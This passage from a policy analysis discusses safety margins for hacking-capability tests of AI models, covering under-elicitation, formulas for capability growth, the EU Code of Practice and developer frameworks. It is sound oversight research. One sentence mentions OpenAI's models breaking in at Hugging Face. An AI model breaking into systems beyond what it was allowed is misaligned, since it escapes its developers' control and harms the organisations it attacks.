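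A tenfold correction would be a bad general rule, though. It comes from 2024 models working on tiny programs, and the baseline gave them no tools. Testers in 2026 usually provide a command line and many turns, so their results already include part of that gain. The multiplier also depends on the model. Gemini 1.5 Pro did slightly worse with Naptime on a single try, and OpenAI gained almost nothing by retraining gpt-oss for hacking. The table is biased towards large effects, since people are more likely to publish those.

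The developer can instead measure the multiplier for its own model by rerunning a sample of the tasks, including ones the model failed, in the strongest set-up it can build. The change in odds is a first estimate, and still a minimum, because outsiders may do better. Goemans and colleagues recommend revising prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning until the testers see no more spurious failures and the gains diminish. They also point out that a state may have private collections of software flaws that no developer can match, and could train a model on them. For errors that testers can't remove, they recommend a capability threshold conservative enough that some unexpected improvement doesn't make the model dangerous.

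### The margin for later improvement

A score can be right on the day of the test and too low a year later because people have built better tools for the same model. Suppose a model can complete tasks that take a human expert L hours, the danger level is T hours, and better tools double what the model can do every E months. It reaches the danger level after

t = E × log₂(T / L)

In an invented example, testers find that a model can complete two-hour tasks, the danger level is eight-hour tasks, and the length of task that models can complete doubles every 12 months. Models would then reach the danger level in 24 months. If the testers missed half of the model's ability, it can already complete four-hour tasks, and models would reach the danger level in 12 months.

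How long the margin must last depends on the type of release. A closed model needs a margin that lasts until the next test, perhaps six months away, while an open-weight model needs one that lasts until attackers switch to something better.

E is very hard to estimate. Axios reported that OpenAI's capture-the-flag scores rose from 27% to 76% in three months, which multiplied the odds of success by nearly nine. But the scores come from two different models, so they are only weak evidence of what outsiders could do with fixed weights.

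An underestimate can also be expressed as lost preparation time. AISI put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in July 2026. Let D be the time in which the leading models double the length of task they can complete, and let r be how much more the testers underestimated the open model than the closed one. Then

remaining lead = measured lead − D × log₂(r)

AISI's comparison doesn't include a doubling time, so the table uses three illustrative values, with zero wherever the formula gives a negative number.

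| Extra underestimate of the open model (r) | D = 4 months | D = 6 months | D = 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 2.7 to 5.7 months | 2.1 to 5.1 months | 1.4 to 4.4 months |
| 1.5 times | 1.7 to 4.7 months | 0.5 to 3.5 months | 0 to 2.3 months |
| 2 times | 0 to 3 months | 0 to 1 month | 0 |

AISI wrote that it had probably underestimated the open models "slightly". If that means 25%, defenders lose between one and three months of an already short lead. The loss is greater when the leading models improve slowly, because the same difference in ability then corresponds to more months.

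An error that affects both kinds of model equally leaves r at 1 and the lead unchanged.

### What rules and frameworks require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) has the most explicit provisions on safety margins. Developers of general-purpose AI can voluntarily follow the code to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. A developer that signs it must include a safety margin when deciding whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin has to account for "under-elicitation" (testing that fails to bring out a model's full ability), improvements in ability after the assessment, the chance that people get around the safeguards, and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. For hacking tests, no signatory can properly account for historical accuracy from public evidence, because nobody has retested a representative sample.

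The Code gives no figure for the safety margin. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, but must define their criteria in advance so that they can't adjust them just before a release.

The Code is more specific about elicitation. Signatories must draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and test it with tools that match those it will have in normal use. Testers need enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to find bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The Code describes 20 working days as appropriate for most tests. Its rules on protecting model weights describe an attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The Code doesn't apply that description to elicitation, although doing so would make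 it much easier to check whether signatories have matched the attackers.

Comparisons with existing models also need a margin. A signatory can do less testing if its model is no riskier than a reference model, but it must allow for measurement error and for missing information about the reference model. The reference model must either predate the Code or have passed a full assessment, and the signatory needs good knowledge of how it works. Arguing that a model scores no higher than a rival's, as Meta did for Code World Model, would not be enough under these rules.

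Signatories must also explain their margins in a report to the EU's AI Office, according to the text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They must update the report if new tools or better test methods undermine it, and at least every six months for their most capable models unless an exemption applies. The Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules from 2 August 2026, according to the institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so there has been little time to see how strictly it will interpret "appropriate".

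OpenAI's rules have moved in the same direction. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its obligations in the EU and California, the company treats a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do and promises "appropriate safety margins", again without a number. As an example, it cites its practice of treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out, which it first applied to hacking with GPT-5.3-Codex. Under this practice, the lower-bound warning affects how OpenAI treats a model, which it didn't do in the cyber part of the GPT-5 report. But the framework doesn't define how much evidence is enough to rule something out, and 30 failures in a row support a much weaker conclusion than 299.

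OpenAI used the rule again in August 2026, this time for Critical, its highest cyber threshold. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development. On 7 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability in a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, reports that after further tests the company concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The precaution was right in this case and gave OpenAI more than three weeks to strengthen its safeguards before the company was sure. One success doesn't show that the margin is the right size, since a rule that treated every model as Critical would also have been right about Astra.

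Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds had no numerical margin either, at least in the versions current in January 2026. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists Anthropic's policy of May 2025 and Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated destructive attacks, and Google DeepMind's was enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm at severe scale. Neither threshold is expressed as a test score, so a developer would have to decide what score corresponds to the threshold before it could set a numerical margin.

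The Forum sets no margin in its 2026 report, but it observes that several companies use tiers of risk that trigger precautions well before risk reaches the level they consider intolerable. The gap between tiers works as a rough margin. The Forum also complains that developers elicit abilities in different ways, which makes their results hard to compare, so even a shared numerical margin would mean different things at different companies. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares these elicitation practices with the Code's standard. Its examples include flexible token limits in hacking tests, which reduce only one source of error.

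METR wrote that its conclusions about GPT-5 held with some margin, but this margin can't be applied to hacking, because METR was judging risks from the model acting autonomously.

### Benefit against probability times harm

The right margin depends on what the developer loses by being wrong. If the release is irreversible, it is worthwhile when

B > p × H

where B is the benefit of releasing the model, p is the added probability of a serious attack and H is the harm such an attack would do. If the developer can respond after release and prevent a share c of the harm, the condition is easier to meet:

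B > p × (1 − c) × H

All the numbers below are invented. The benefit is 100 units, the harm is 5,000 units, and the developer's tests suggest a 1% chance of a serious attack. The developer of the closed model can prevent 90% of the harm.

| | Open weights | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of release | 100 | 100 |
| Expected harm at the estimated 1% | 50 | 5 |
| Expected harm if the odds are ten times higher (9.2%) | 459 | 46 |
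| Highest probability at which release is worthwhile | 2% | 20% |

Both releases look worthwhile if the probability is 1%. If the true probability is double that, publishing the weights is no longer worthwhile, but the closed release would still be worthwhile with an error nearly twenty times as large. A tenfold error in the odds, like the one in Google's memory-corruption results, would reverse only the decision to publish the weights.

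The calculation leaves out several things. A tenfold error in a test score needn't mean a tenfold error in the chance of an attack, since attackers may lack a motive or face other obstacles. Open weights may bring larger benefits than a closed model, and a benefit of 150 would raise the break-even probability in the example to 3%. Because p covers only added risk, it is lower if equally dangerous weights are already public. There is also no agreed way to measure attacks and benefits in the same unit. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that somebody has to make before the safety argument starts.

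Even so, a developer that publishes weights should be able to say how large an error would have changed its decision, and compare that with the errors in its own tests.

### What excess caution costs

With a wide margin, a developer would restrict many harmless models. Suppose it wants to restrict any model that can actually solve half of a set of dangerous tasks. With a margin of 400 points, it would have to restrict every model that scores above 9%. Some of those would be dangerous models that the tests had underestimated, but others could solve only about 9% of the tasks.

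The greatest drawback of withholding a model is that defenders lose a useful tool. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a period in which defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good models. OpenAI has an interest in this argument because it sells access to such models, but the argument is sound. While a developer withholds a model for six months, outside defenders cannot use it to find flaws, and the delay protects nobody if attackers can get a similar model elsewhere.

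Giving vetted defenders limited access reduces the harm of holding a model back, but not equally for all defenders. The Frontier Model Forum warns that smaller organisations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements, and so lose access. A hospital or a volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need help more than a large technology company does. Vetting can also fail, because people can fake credentials and trusted organisations can have malicious insiders.

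Open weights have advantages that restricted access can't provide. AISI points out that users can run an open model privately, without sending data to the developer, and can depend on it because nobody can change or withdraw it. A defender with confidential code may be unable to use AI without that privacy. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to weights.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports how caution affected the company's work. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered. Many of Astra's training and testing jobs had also stopped until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, though it moved safety work first. These effects can't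 all be attributed to a cyber margin, because OpenAI was also responding to its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

A developer can still release a closed model after giving it a precautionary label, though. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's broad release, with stronger protections against harmful hacking, on 3 September, two days after the company concluded that the model was Critical. In that case the margin mostly meant extra spending, some delay and probably some legitimate requests blocked by the filters. Developers of open-weight models have no equivalent compromise.

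### Alternatives to a wider margin

A safety margin allows for error in estimates of a model's hacking ability but doesn't reduce that error. Other measures can reduce it, which lets a developer use a smaller margin and block fewer harmless models.

| Measure | What it improves | Can it affect the release of weights? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access through the developer's service before weights | Elicitation | Yes, if testers finish in time | Delays the benefits of open weights |
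| Outside elicitation contest | Elicitation | Yes, if held before release | Covers only the tasks in the contest |
| Publishing the test set-up | Interpretation of the score | Only if outsiders see it before release | Doesn't find the missing ability |
| Retesting after release | Knowledge of later improvement | No | Open weights are already out |

For an open release, the most useful of these is offering the model through the developer's own service before publishing the weights, because the developer can still decide not to publish them. The Code lists this as a possible safeguard. Its value depends on the quality of the testing. To illustrate with the invented numbers from the release decision, suppose there is a 90% chance that the true probability of an attack is 1% and a 10% chance that it is 9%. Publishing the weights immediately gives an expected net benefit of 10 units. Waiting three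 months loses a quarter of the benefit, but if testing always reveals a dangerous model, the expected net benefit rises to 22.5. If testing catches only half of the dangerous cases, the expected net benefit is about 4, which is worse than publishing immediately.

A short wait with weak testing can therefore be worse than no wait. Moonshot's eleven-day wait for Kimi K3 included about seven working days, roughly a third of the time considered appropriate for a test under the Code. Outside testers also need more than ordinary access, which a developer can provide by giving selected testers a version without refusals and letting them fine-tune it on the developer's servers.

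Because outsiders often find a better set-up than the developer did, the developer could hold a contest, with a prize for any vetted team that substantially beats the developer's score on private tasks. If each team independently had a 20% chance of finding a major improvement (another invented figure), the chance that at least one of ten teams found one would be 89%. Real teams would try many of the same ideas, so the true figure would be lower. Computing costs needn't be a great obstacle, since clearbluejar's experiments with a code scanner cost about $12. But a contest with only capture-the-flag tasks would repeat OpenAI's mistake with gpt-oss, so some of the tasks should involve finding flaws in large, real programs.

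Publishing the set-up is the easiest measure. Readers can then judge whether the score is likely to be too high or too low, and others can try to beat it, as with Meta's report on Code World Model. A developer may have good reason to keep some details of an effective attack scaffold private, but it can disclose budgets and attempt counts without helping attackers much.

Retesting after release works well for closed models because the developer can add safeguards when a better scaffold appears. The Code supports this by requiring signatories to give outside evaluators free access to the most capable released version and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. For open weights, defenders can still learn from retesting that a released model has become more dangerous, and the developer can learn how large an error to allow for next time.
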